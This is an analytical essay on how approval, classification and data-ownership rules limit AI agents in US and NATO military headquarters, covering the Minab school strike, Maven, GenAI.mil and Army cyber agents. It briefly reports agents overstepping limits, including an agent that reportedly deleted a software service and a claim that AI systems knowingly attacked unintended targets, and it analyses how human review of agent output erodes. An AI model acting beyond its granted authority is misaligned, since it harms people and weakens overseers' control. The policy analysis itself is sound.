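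Partial access is more dangerous than no access. An agent that lacks a single report, such as one about a bridge, will still produce an order that looks complete, and nothing in it will show that the report is missing. Becker compares an agent without context or data to a three-year-old who needs very specific instructions. The comparison understates the danger because an agent's plan, unlike a three-year-old's, could be mistaken for a staff officer's.

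The agent makes worse mistakes when it can't tell that data is missing or out of date. If an owner has locked a database, the agent gets an error message and can warn the captain that it has not seen the intelligence. If no catalogue lists the database, the agent doesn't know it exists and can't warn the captain. An old record is the worst case, because it looks the same to the agent as a current one. The agent might read that the bridge is open and has a load limit of 60 tonnes, when that was correct last month but no longer is.

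A headquarters can reduce this danger without giving the agent access to more data. It could require every draft to show the age of each record and the sources the agent could not reach. The tasking system could also hold any order based on a road report more than a day old until an officer confirms the route. But in a war some report is nearly always late, and officers on a busy night desk will be tempted to click past the warning.

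### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while Kane and Chaudhry put the death toll at 156. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility. However, Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

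KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* describes satellite images from 2013 that show the school as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 show dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

A data silo is one explanation for the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, says an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. MIDB, the database at the centre of the system, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years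 late.

The January orders did not close this gap in time. The strike came 20 days after the deadline for opening intelligence data, and at least two intelligence databases reportedly still had no connection to the target database months later. A catalogue alone could have shown that the analyst's tool existed, but someone would still have had to connect it, or think to search it for one building in Minab.

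Other accounts explain the failure differently. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the platform that staff use to develop targets. If this is right, officials knew the information was old and went ahead, and they might also have ignored a link to the analyst's note.

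The data owner's priorities may have mattered too. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the target database. The New York Times reported that the agency concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and that Iran's navy, whose base the military thought it was hitting, had not historically been a top concern. Until the war began, the agency would have gained little from keeping old naval entries up to date.

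The role of AI is the most disputed point. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Anthropic's model Claude was running inside Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reports that it helped identify points of interest and did not directly create targets.

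Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that the compound had probably been on a target list that people compiled over decades. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed the analysts. Albergotti thinks AI would probably not have made the same mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible but untested, and the article appeared less than three weeks after the strike. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that investigators had found that AI-assisted targeting and outdated intelligence both contributed to the strike. Palantir, which makes Maven's software, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

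Palantir has an obvious interest in the answer, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection. Even if its statement is true, it would offer little comfort, because software can work as designed and still display an outdated entry for a building that is a school.

The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this, but they are not public. Investigators gave them to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. By July leaders had still not ordered a standard review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent as *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). That month *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported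 that members of Congress were demanding the findings. Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released them.

The cause therefore remains unestablished, and several of these explanations could be true together. The case still counts against the view that silos restrain machines, because the published accounts largely agree that the information about the site was out of date, and none describes the gap as slowing the campaign. But it is only one case, and it became known because it went so badly. Cases in which an owner's refusal keeps a poor agent out of a headquarters usually go unreported.

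Old records are more dangerous when staff must approve targets quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that one listed site in a hundred changes its use each year. After seven years, the reported age of the Minab imagery, about 7 percent of the entries would be wrong (1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.07), or nearly 70 in a list of 1,000 targets. Staff who review ten targets a week have a fair chance of catching these errors, but to approve the whole list in a day they would need far more reviewers or would have to trust the database.

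The Yeshiva World reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. These changes are sensible, and they depend on giving the software more data.

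Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases. There is good reason to withhold write access, because software that misclassified a school as a barracks could spread the error to every system that uses the entry. But if Maven detects a school that is listed as a military base and nobody corrects the entry, the next staff to open it will see the same error. The people who could make such corrections are scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 it was hard to find anyone to fill the jobs.

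## Whether the limits hold when leaders want speed

Pentagon leaders could remove many of the limits on AI agents without asking Congress, because the secretary of war can rewrite or waive the Pentagon's own directives, instructions and guides. Only Congress can change limits set by statute. Executive orders and presidential memoranda bind the Pentagon until the president changes them.

### Which limits a leader can waive

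Accreditation is based partly on statute. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its systems in proportion to the risk. The seven-step framework and the independent assessor, however, come from Pentagon instructions and standards shared across agencies. Hegseth could therefore replace the ATO with something much quicker, but he would still be legally responsible for protecting the planning agent's server.

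Classification rests mainly on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. Hegseth cannot waive a president's order or authorize anyone else to waive it, although he can declassify information that his own department classified. Statutes separately protect nuclear weapons designs and punish some leaks. DISA's rules on impact levels are mostly department policy, so they are easier to relax.

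Data owners have the weakest legal protection. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the sharing of personal records, and a contract may limit what the government can do with a company's interface. But a depot that withholds its fuel figures can usually cite only a local rule or a habit.

| Limit | Main basis | Could the Pentagon waive it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a system in proportion to its risk | Statute | No |
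| The ATO and the seven-step framework | Pentagon instructions and shared federal standards | Largely |
| Secret and top-secret labels | Executive order, with statutes for nuclear secrets | No, but it can declassify its own information |
| Impact levels | Mostly Pentagon policy | Largely |
| Privacy of Americans' records | Statute and executive order | No |
| A depot's refusal to share fuel figures | Pentagon policy or habit | Yes |
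| Human judgement over the use of force | Pentagon directive | Yes, in principle |
| An officer reading a convoy order | The headquarters' own practice | There is nothing to waive |

The limits with the firmest legal basis protect secrets, privacy and computers. No rule above the headquarters requires anyone to read the orders the night desk sends, so a leader who wants them sent faster doesn't need a waiver to skip this step.

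### The Barrier Removal Board

In its January strategy, the Department of War told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board". The board can waive non-statutory requirements and escalate other obstacles "for immediate resolution". If a sponsor cannot get an authorizing official's approval, the board may be able to waive the rule the official relies on.

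Michael also hears data owners' reasons for refusing the chief AI office and receives monthly reports on how fast the pace-setting projects are moving. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's briefing for contractors, adds that a companion memorandum made him the Pentagon's only chief technology officer and created a second body, the CTO Action Group, which also clears "bureaucratic blockers". Giving one official all these roles saves time, but it also means that the person who hears the case for keeping a rule is answerable for the projects the rule delays. The strategy does not say who should argue for the rule.

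Suppose the planning agent has waited four months for an independent assessor. Its sponsor could ask the board to let the programme office's own engineers do the tests. The authorizing official would still have to sign, but would have weaker evidence and would know that the board wanted the agent in use. The strategy doesn't specify who would accept the extra risk.

Courtney, by contrast, criticises the board for dealing with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused a delay, and for creating no standing route by which one service would normally accept another's approved model. This is partly an advantage for anyone who values the limits, because a rule waived for one project still applies to the rest. But if the board granted the same waiver every month, it would in effect abolish the rule without announcing it.

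There appears to be no public record of any specific waiver, so outsiders cannot check whether this has happened. Kane and Chaudhry credit the Pentagon with removing non-statutory barriers over eighteen months, an effort that began before the board existed. Some of those barriers were surely pointless paperwork, but without a list, outsiders cannot tell how many were necessary tests.

The government has written a more careful waiver elsewhere. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets them make exceptions. An exception lasts at most a year and requires measures to reduce the risk. The head of the agency must also report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days, and cannot delegate the task. The January strategy sets no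 comparable conditions for the board. Adding an expiry date and a named signatory would take very little time, and a later official could see what the board had waived and why.

### What Congress has required

The defence act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains duties that the board cannot waive. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the act's main AI provisions under "cyberspace-related matters", beside cybersecurity and information technology, and much of their content fits that heading. Section 1512 set a 180-day deadline for a policy on AI cybersecurity, which fell in mid-June 2026. Section 1513 requires security standards for AI that extend the Pentagon's existing cyber rules, and section 1515 adds AI to mandatory cybersecurity training.

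Section 1533 goes further by requiring a cross-functional team to write a framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. This is close to the capability evaluation that Kane and Chaudhry want.

These provisions mostly require the Pentagon to write rules but don't set their content. The board cannot waive the requirement for an assessment framework, but the individual tests in it will probably be department policy, which the board could waive for a favoured project.

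A statute also does little if nobody carries it out. In August, Kane and Chaudhry found that the assessment team was among the bodies still missing, although its deadline had passed. The Pentagon needed no waiver to miss the deadline and faced no immediate penalty. For a headquarters that wanted an independent test of its agent that month, the unimplemented law was no more useful than a waived policy.

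The defense authorization bills for 2027 suggest that Congress has noticed. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reads both chambers' versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate's version contains many reporting requirements and restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Those officials would face a personal consequence for missing a deadline, which the 2026 provisions on AI seem to lack. Neither bill was binding as of mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

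### Claude and the Iran campaign

The Pentagon's new approach faced its first serious test seven weeks after the strategy. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that Claude was the first of the most advanced commercial models on classified American networks. In February, after Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use, Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for foreign adversaries. Claude was still running inside Maven when the campaign against Iran began on 28 February.

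Three sets of targeting figures have circulated since, and they count different things. Kane and Chaudhry cite The Washington Post as reporting that Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The word "generate" is in dispute, because The New York Times describes a smaller role for Claude. The second set, from Pentagon data, gives a total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The third concerns how many targets staff could process. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, as saying that image-recognition software raised the number from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

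The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day (13,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 342). If the agency official is right, staff with Claude could process nearly fifteen times as many targets as the military struck on an average day, and about three times as many without it. Some processed targets never become strikes, and the opening day was far busier than average. Still, preparing targets probably didn't hold the campaign back for most of those 38 days.

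The military could therefore have spent some of the time saved on rechecking targets. Whether it did is not public, but the strike on the school in Minab on the first day suggests it may not have. Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes without bringing strategic success or changing how America fights.

### From May to December

On 1 May the Pentagon widened its choice of models. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as companies that would deploy AI on networks at IL6 and IL7. According to Kane and Chaudhry, only one vendor of frontier models had clearance for the most highly classified networks before then, and the Pentagon did not add evaluators, facilities or legal staff to match. Even with an agreement, a company still has to install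 its product, and an authorizing official has to accept the system that contains it.

The president's memorandum followed on 5 June. It required agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers" and gave the Pentagon 120 days to change its buying procedures so that new models could arrive quickly. It also required testing of both security and function. Kane and Chaudhry write that it mandates deploying new models within a month, but the public text gives no number of days for deployment, so the 30-day target appears to rest on Hegseth's strategy alone. The memorandum also gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons and required him to review it every year. Annual review makes a policy limit more likely to keep up with the technology, but it also gives opponents a regular chance to weaken the limit.

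Agent Network came later in June. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the chief AI office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir supplies the underlying command-and-control technology, and Lumbra, a smaller company, supplies software that coordinates the agents.

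The announcement includes an explicit limit on authority: Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders remain in charge of every decision. This is clearer than anything in the security rules about who must act before an order takes effect. But it appears in a press release about one product, and the Pentagon could drop it without a waiver. It would also still allow agents to decide which options reach the commander, which Talbert sees as the danger. The official who spoke to Defense One expected that governing all the agents now spreading through the department would be nearly impossible.

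On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI. Until then the portal had offered only Google's Gemini. Ten days later Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work using Anthropic's models had moved to other companies, and that the rest was due to move by the end of September.

A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in August, but an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in September. Seventeen former national security officials asked the appeals court in October to rehear the case. Michael said that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

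The push for speed has continued into December. An internal memo set near-term deadlines for Autonomous Warfare Command two months after Hegseth proposed it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new headquarters could write down from the start which AI products an officer must read before they take effect. Adding that rule will be harder once the staff have settled into a routine.

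### How long approval took

The best-documented delay is in adding ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon promised both when it unveiled the portal on 9 December 2025 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), and they arrived 265 days later. The strategy's target is to have new models in use within 30 days of their public release.

| Step | Start | End | Days |
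|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy's target for a new model | Public release | In use | 30 |
| ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | Promise, 9 December 2025 | In use, 31 August 2026 | 265 |
| First demonstrations of the pace-setting projects | Strategy, 9 January 2026 | Deadline missed, July 2026 | More than 180 |
| Moving classified work off Anthropic's models | Designation, late February 2026 | About 90 percent done, 10 September 2026 | About 195 |

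The 265-day wait for ChatGPT and Grok was almost nine times the target, but the two are not directly comparable. The wait was for two companies' first arrival on a platform, which can involve contracts and engineering as well as security. The target is mainly about keeping models up to date, and a new version on an already approved system usually needs no new ATO. A fairer test would be how quickly the next version of ChatGPT reaches GenAI.mil after its public release. The Pentagon does not seem to have published such figures.

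Security review took up part of the 265 days. According to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, ChatGPT won approval for unclassified work only after months of security testing. Both models cleared IL5, the highest unclassified level. Nobody has said how the 265 days were divided between testing, negotiation and waiting, so it would be wrong to attribute all of them to accreditation.

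Long reviews matter more when models change quickly. Suppose a company releases a new model every 60 days and each review takes 180 days. If the first model's review starts on its release day, the company will have released three more models by the time staff can use it. If reviewers also start on each later model as it appears, staff get an upgrade every 60 days but stay three releases behind.

Staff fall further behind if the reviewers can handle only one model at a time. The reviewers finish model 1 on day 180, then start on model 4 and finish it on day 360. Meanwhile, staff keep using model 1 and fall five releases behind before they can switch. With a 30-day review, staff would have the newest model for half of every 60-day release cycle and the previous one for the other half.

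An older model can still be a good choice. After six months of public use, thousands of people outside the military have found its faults, and the headquarters can learn from what they found. Fuel planning may not need the newest model. The delay does more harm where models improve fast or where an enemy uses a newer one. It also does little to prevent autonomy creep, because the captain can stop reading an old model's drafts as easily as a new one's.

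What the staff got may matter more than the date. When the Pentagon announced the classified agreements in May, it claimed that GenAI.mil users had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Yet Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an unnamed official as saying of the same platform, "I can't build agents." The official said that other programs had no automated way to connect to GenAI.mil and that it could not work inside an email inbox. The official also reported using Claude at home to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

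Both accounts could be true if many of the Pentagon's "agents" are saved instructions for a chatbot. ChatGPT's first military version offers chat, files, projects and customised assistants, with more features to come. A logistics officer could upload a fuel spreadsheet and ask for a draft order, but without connections to other systems the software could not fetch that night's readiness report or write to the tasking system. On this platform, at least, the restriction on access still applied in September, eight months after Hegseth told the department to remove the obstacles.

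### Replacing Anthropic's models

Approval requirements can also slow the removal of a model. An official can switch off the planning agent without an ATO, but its replacement must be part of an approved system. If the headquarters has only one approved model, staff must do its work by hand once it is switched off, so they may keep using it even if they distrust it.

The Pentagon was in roughly that position in February. It reached agreements with eight other companies about two months after it designated Anthropic a risk. On 10 September, more than six months after the designation, it still had to move about a tenth of the classified work. Michael has since called the dependence on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

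Accreditation probably explains only some of this delay. Other contractors had also built Claude into their products, and staff had built their routines around it. Michael told reporters in September that Maven had moved "months ago", although it was among the most demanding uses. Maven's users had tried both ChatGPT and Grok by then. Michael said, though he had an obvious interest in saying so, that they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster.

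Soldiers may well have been using replacement models in Maven, a classified targeting system, before office staff could use ChatGPT for unclassified paperwork on GenAI.mil. This is partly because Maven was already approved and the rules allowed it to take a new model as a component. Leaders also needed Maven more. But that order of events should worry anyone who expects review to be slowest where a mistake could kill people.

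Government can act much faster when a legal order is enough. According to Michael, Anthropic once refused to pull back a model whose safeguards people had learned to bypass, and the government put it under export controls within two hours. Such an order restricts a company's sales but does not give a military staff another tool.

A headquarters should have a second model approved before it needs one, which the eight agreements should make easier. The staff would also have to test that model in the same job, because a substitute that misreads road reports would be little use if the original were disconnected. It also helps if captains still know how to write a resupply order, since they can take over without an ATO.

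### Which limits held in wartime

Several limits did not hold during the Iran campaign. The Pentagon kept using a model from a company it had just declared a security risk. This was not necessarily reckless, because removing the model suddenly at the start of a war could have been more dangerous than phasing it out. If CNN's sources are right, staff also overrode built-in warnings to recheck old intelligence before the strike in Minab. That would be a more serious failure, because the warnings appeared on screen and concerned the decision itself.

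Other limits stayed in place during the same period. Testers spent months testing ChatGPT while the Pentagon's leaders publicly attacked delay. GenAI.mil still had no automated connections in September. After the changes that followed Minab, Maven could point out inconsistent intelligence but still could not rewrite the official target database.

Most of the limits that held take work to remove. A missing connection stays missing until an engineer builds it, and a database stays closed to an agent until somebody creates an account with write permission. Busy people leave these limits in place. But a check by a person takes effort every time, so it disappears as soon as people are too busy. The night desk's half-hour rule is dangerous for the same reason, because the order goes out when everyone is busy. A tasking system that held every order until an officer opened it would make the check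 a limit that takes work to remove.

Checks can also weaken when there are too few people to carry them out. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that government auditors found the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Even if the Barrier Removal Board had left all of the office's rules in force, three people would have struggled to apply them across a department with more than three million potential users.

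Some limits therefore survive in war, but it is too early to say whether they would last through a bigger one. Steckler expects most barriers to fall only in a total war, and the Iran campaign was a limited one in which staff could apparently process far more targets than the military struck. In a single night of a war with China, a headquarters might lose its links to other commands, half its staff and most of its time to make decisions. Somebody would then have a strong case for connecting the planning agent to the tasking system, which might take an engineer only an hour.

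## Whether agents do more where the limits are weaker

If accreditation, classification and data ownership restrain AI agents, agents should have more access and authority where these limits are weaker. This is hard to test because networks with lighter rules usually differ in other ways. They tend to have more users, more routine work and less at stake, and any of these could explain what agents do there.

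### Half a million agents on the unclassified network

On 10 March 2026 Google added a tool called Agent Designer to GenAI.mil. It builds an agent from a user's description of a task in ordinary language. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026), the agents have an ATO for unclassified work at IL5. That one approval appears to cover whatever agents the staff create, so a clerk could build one without dealing with an authorizing official.

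Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, expected users to build a handful of agents. They built more than 40,000 in the first week, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page. The count passed 103,000 by mid-April. On 1 May the Pentagon claimed hundreds of thousands, but two weeks later *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) told a House subcommittee that the portal had deployed over 60,000. The Google-sponsored page puts the total above half a million by November. These figures can't all be counts of the same thing, and Stanley's may exclude agents that one person built and never shared.

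The totals are also a poor guide to how much work the agents do. By mid-April staff had used them about 1.1 million times, an average of fewer than 11 uses per agent. Breaking Defense reported 180,000 uses a week, which is less than two per agent. A few popular agents may have run thousands of times, so many of the others probably ran only once or twice.

Most of the known tasks are office work. Google's *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) suggests meeting notes, award nominations and checklists for large projects. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* adds lessons-learned reports and financial data analysis. Some agents do work closer to running a headquarters. They draft staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require, or give guidance on the law of armed conflict. However, an agent on this network cannot read secret readiness reports, so its estimate will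 lack much of what a joint headquarters needs.

There appears to be no public example of a GenAI.mil agent that writes to a tasking system or any other operational system. The public record shows that agents have access to unclassified documents, but not that they have authority to act. When Breaking Defense raised the danger of runaway agents, such as one at Amazon that reportedly deleted a software service and caused a 13-hour outage, a Pentagon official pointed to the IL5 approval. That approval mainly concerns how a system protects information. The lack of connections to operational systems is better protection against this kind of accident, because an agent cannot delete a system it cannot write to.

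An agent can still gain informal authority if nobody reads its drafts. A person is supposed to review them, but the Pentagon has lost staff while the war with Iran has added work. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) that staff are "pressurized to use" the tools. Glassman described telling a short-handed team to use GenAI.mil for a report it owed Congress. About a week later, the team returned with what it called its best report in five years. Glassman did not say how closely anyone had checked it, and does not expect hard measures of what the tools achieve. In June, Fortune (2026) described the quality of the Pentagon's AI-assisted work as still unproven.

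One product at IL5 comes closer to the planning agent. In August, the business software company Salesforce announced that its Agentforce agents had approval at that level. Salesforce's *Missionforce National Security Unveils IL5-Authorized AI Agents and Apps* (2026) describes an agent that compares readiness logs with supply inventories, finds that a depot is short of a part and starts a procurement order "for human review". Such an agent would have write access but almost no authority. The example is a vendor's account of what its product can do and names no unit that uses the product this way. If a customer removed the review step, the software would apparently need no new connection to place the order.

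### More serious work behind stricter limits

The Pentagon began on the unclassified network because most of the users were there, Emil Michael said in Bloomberg Law's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026), and classified and top-secret networks would follow. The Pentagon did not cite easier rules as a reason. Six months later, James Mazol, one of Michael's deputies, still described extending GenAI.mil's models to those networks as a plan, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). By then 1.7 million people had used the portal.

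Stricter limits probably account for part of that wait. But Stanley said at the same conference that a shortage of computing power worried the Pentagon and the whole industry. A secret network needs its own servers, so the shortage could delay agents there even if every authorizing official approved them immediately.

The software that already runs on classified networks does far more consequential work. In May Maven had over 50,000 users, against 1.2 million for GenAI.mil, but Stanley credited Maven with cutting the time needed to coordinate targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. During the Iran campaign, Maven's team connected new sources of signals intelligence and met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. The War Data Platform's team set up two-way sharing with systems such as GATES, which handles military air cargo and passengers, and TRAC2ES,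 which manages the evacuation of patients.

"Two-way" means that data can flow back into a system people use to move aircraft loads and the wounded. Stanley did not say whether software can start such an update by itself, but two-way flow is still closer to operational write access than anything known from GenAI.mil.

The headquarters projects most like the planning agent also belong to the big regional commands, which handle much secret data. Stanley's office is developing an "agentic" command project with European Command, and it supports a tool at Indo-Pacific Command for decisions about supplies and risk. In a June 2025 tabletop exercise, Indo-Pacific Command tested Thunderforge agents that criticise war plans and look for weaknesses the planners missed, according to *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by beSpacific. Neither Agent Network nor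 any of these projects is publicly known to issue orders without human involvement, although such a case might well be secret.

The unclassified network has many more agents, but agents on the stricter networks do more important work. Under a simple version of the friction argument, the more important work would be on the unclassified network. The most likely reason it isn't is that leaders put engineers and money where the military need was greatest. Maven's developers sat with analysts from 2017 onwards, studied their work and built the connections they needed. A clerk who uses Agent Designer fills in a form without an engineer's help.

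This means that a determined sponsor can overcome heavy limits, and that light limits do not give an agent useful connections. The limits may still have slowed Maven's growth.

### A command that runs its own network

US Army Cyber Command is a good test of the friction argument because it operates and defends the Army's network as well as using it. An agent that searches this network for intruders mostly needs traffic records and security alerts, which the command already controls. Its developers therefore have fewer outside data owners to persuade than developers building an agent for a logistics section.

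Agents got access quickly. The command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026. By August the task force had built and trained agents, which took about 45 days, and 17 "mission elements" were searching the Pentagon's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. The task force has only eight to ten people and avoids the leading commercial models, partly because of their running costs. It is unclear which authorizing official approved the agents, or whether they run under an existing approval.

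The agents' authority has grown much more slowly. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in August that no agent could accept a risk on its own behalf. In October, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that agents train in a closed test environment before they work on the live network. People check the agents' work and retrain them between tasks. Eubank said that no agent had yet strayed, and that the command intends to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

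*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may perform a given task unsupervised. This is the opposite of autonomy creep, because somebody has to decide on each increase in authority. A similar board in the joint headquarters would have had to discuss the half-hour rule before the night desk adopted it. The weakness of the Cyber Command board is that it belongs to the command that benefits when agents work faster, and nobody outside the command is known to have a veto.

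Supervision may also become harder to sustain. Eubank said an agent finished in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or about 125 working days. If checking this work takes a tenth of the time an officer needs to do it, one officer would need more than 12 days to check two days of output, and the command would need about six officers to keep up with one agent. Ceder reports that the agent teams check in with their human colleagues every day, which is useful but is not the same as humans approving each action.

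The Army plans to go further with Project Griffin. Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* describes a system that would sort real threats from false alarms, automatically isolate computers or block traffic, and record every action. In October, about two months after the deadline for proposals, Harper (2026) reported in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* that Amazon Web Services and the technology company World Wide Technology had received pilot contracts worth $2.6 million in total.

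Here the agent would have real authority, though the Army has not decided how much. Brandon Pugh, its principal cyber adviser, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that agents might respond together with a human operator or "perhaps in the future even autonomously". He said this raises questions of policy and law.

The planned controls are more specific than those in the ordinary security rules. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* lists seven kinds of permitted action, from temporary firewall blocks to repairing vulnerable software. Administrators could stop pending actions with a "master kill switch" and undo the agents' commands. They could also set how confident the system must be of an attack before it takes a particular action.

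These thresholds would in effect set the agent's authority. Suppose p is the chance that an alert is a real attack, L is the loss from leaving an attacker alone, and C is the loss from cutting off a harmless computer. Acting makes sense on average when pL > (1 − p)C, that is, when p > C/(C + L). If L is nine times C, the agent should act whenever p exceeds 10 percent. At exactly that threshold, nine out of ten of the computers it cuts off would be harmless.

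But L and C fall on different people. Cyber Command gets the blame for an intruder, while a false alarm might hurt a fuel depot whose computer goes offline on the night the planning agent needs its figures. The undo function would restore the computer, but the hours would still be lost. The command therefore has a reason to set the threshold low, and it could lower the threshold later without new software or new access. This makes it valuable to require that administrators can audit the thresholds, as long as someone outside the command also reads the results.

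The Army plans to give agents more authority on enemy networks than on its own. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents outlining ECHOTRIBBLE, a mainly offensive programme in which agents would navigate an enemy's systems on their own and "neutralize" targets, for instance by disabling or deleting them. The Army would not need approval from the enemy's authorizing officials or data owners. The plan is consistent with the friction argument, since agents would have the most authority where these particular limits are absent. But the programme is at an early stage, and the wish to attack faster than human hackers can could explain it on its own. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whose organisation wants a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that such a mandate would be "incredibly dangerous", because AI systems have knowingly attacked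 unintended targets.

### NATO's version of Maven

NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by its communications agency, NCIA. The purchase was one of NATO's fastest, taking six months from when the requirement was stated. The allies had agreed to buy from a single supplier, so no competitive bidding slowed it down. NATO's military headquarters told Janes, a defence publisher, that Maven was already in use in nine member countries.

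Approval was also fast by NATO's standards. The eight-person team behind the system got authority to operate on the secure network in under six months. Col. Arnel David, the team's American director, called this a record in a talk that AFCEA covered. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system met all its technical requirements on 22 June 2026, nearly fifteen months after the purchase. By the end of that month it also had full accreditation from a separate body, the NATO Security Accreditation Board.

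NATO took under six months, which is quicker than the twelve to eighteen months that Kane and Chaudhry give for a single American approval, though it fits Courtney's lower estimate. It is hard to conclude from this that NATO's limits are weaker, because Maven had already run for years in the United States and was a mature product with powerful sponsors by the time NATO reviewed it.

The system was in use before it was fully accredited. In *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, Rozouvan cites David as saying that people built more than 50 applications during 2025 and deployed them across the operational force. NATO owns the data and keeps it on its own servers, which removes some arguments with data owners, though members still decide what national data to contribute. The system follows two NATO standards for attaching security labels to data, and David praised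 its controls on who may see what.

David described the full accreditation as permission to use the system "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". This allows the system to run but does not specify what the software may decide. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, NATO tested automated scripting and automated responses by the opposing force. Planners can edit and reuse the storylines that the software drafts, and NATO Allied Command Transformation stresses that people keep ownership of the exercise design. An automated opposing force can surprise the staff in an exercise, but it cannot send real forces into danger. For actual operations, the public record shows access to a classified network but no authority to act without a person.

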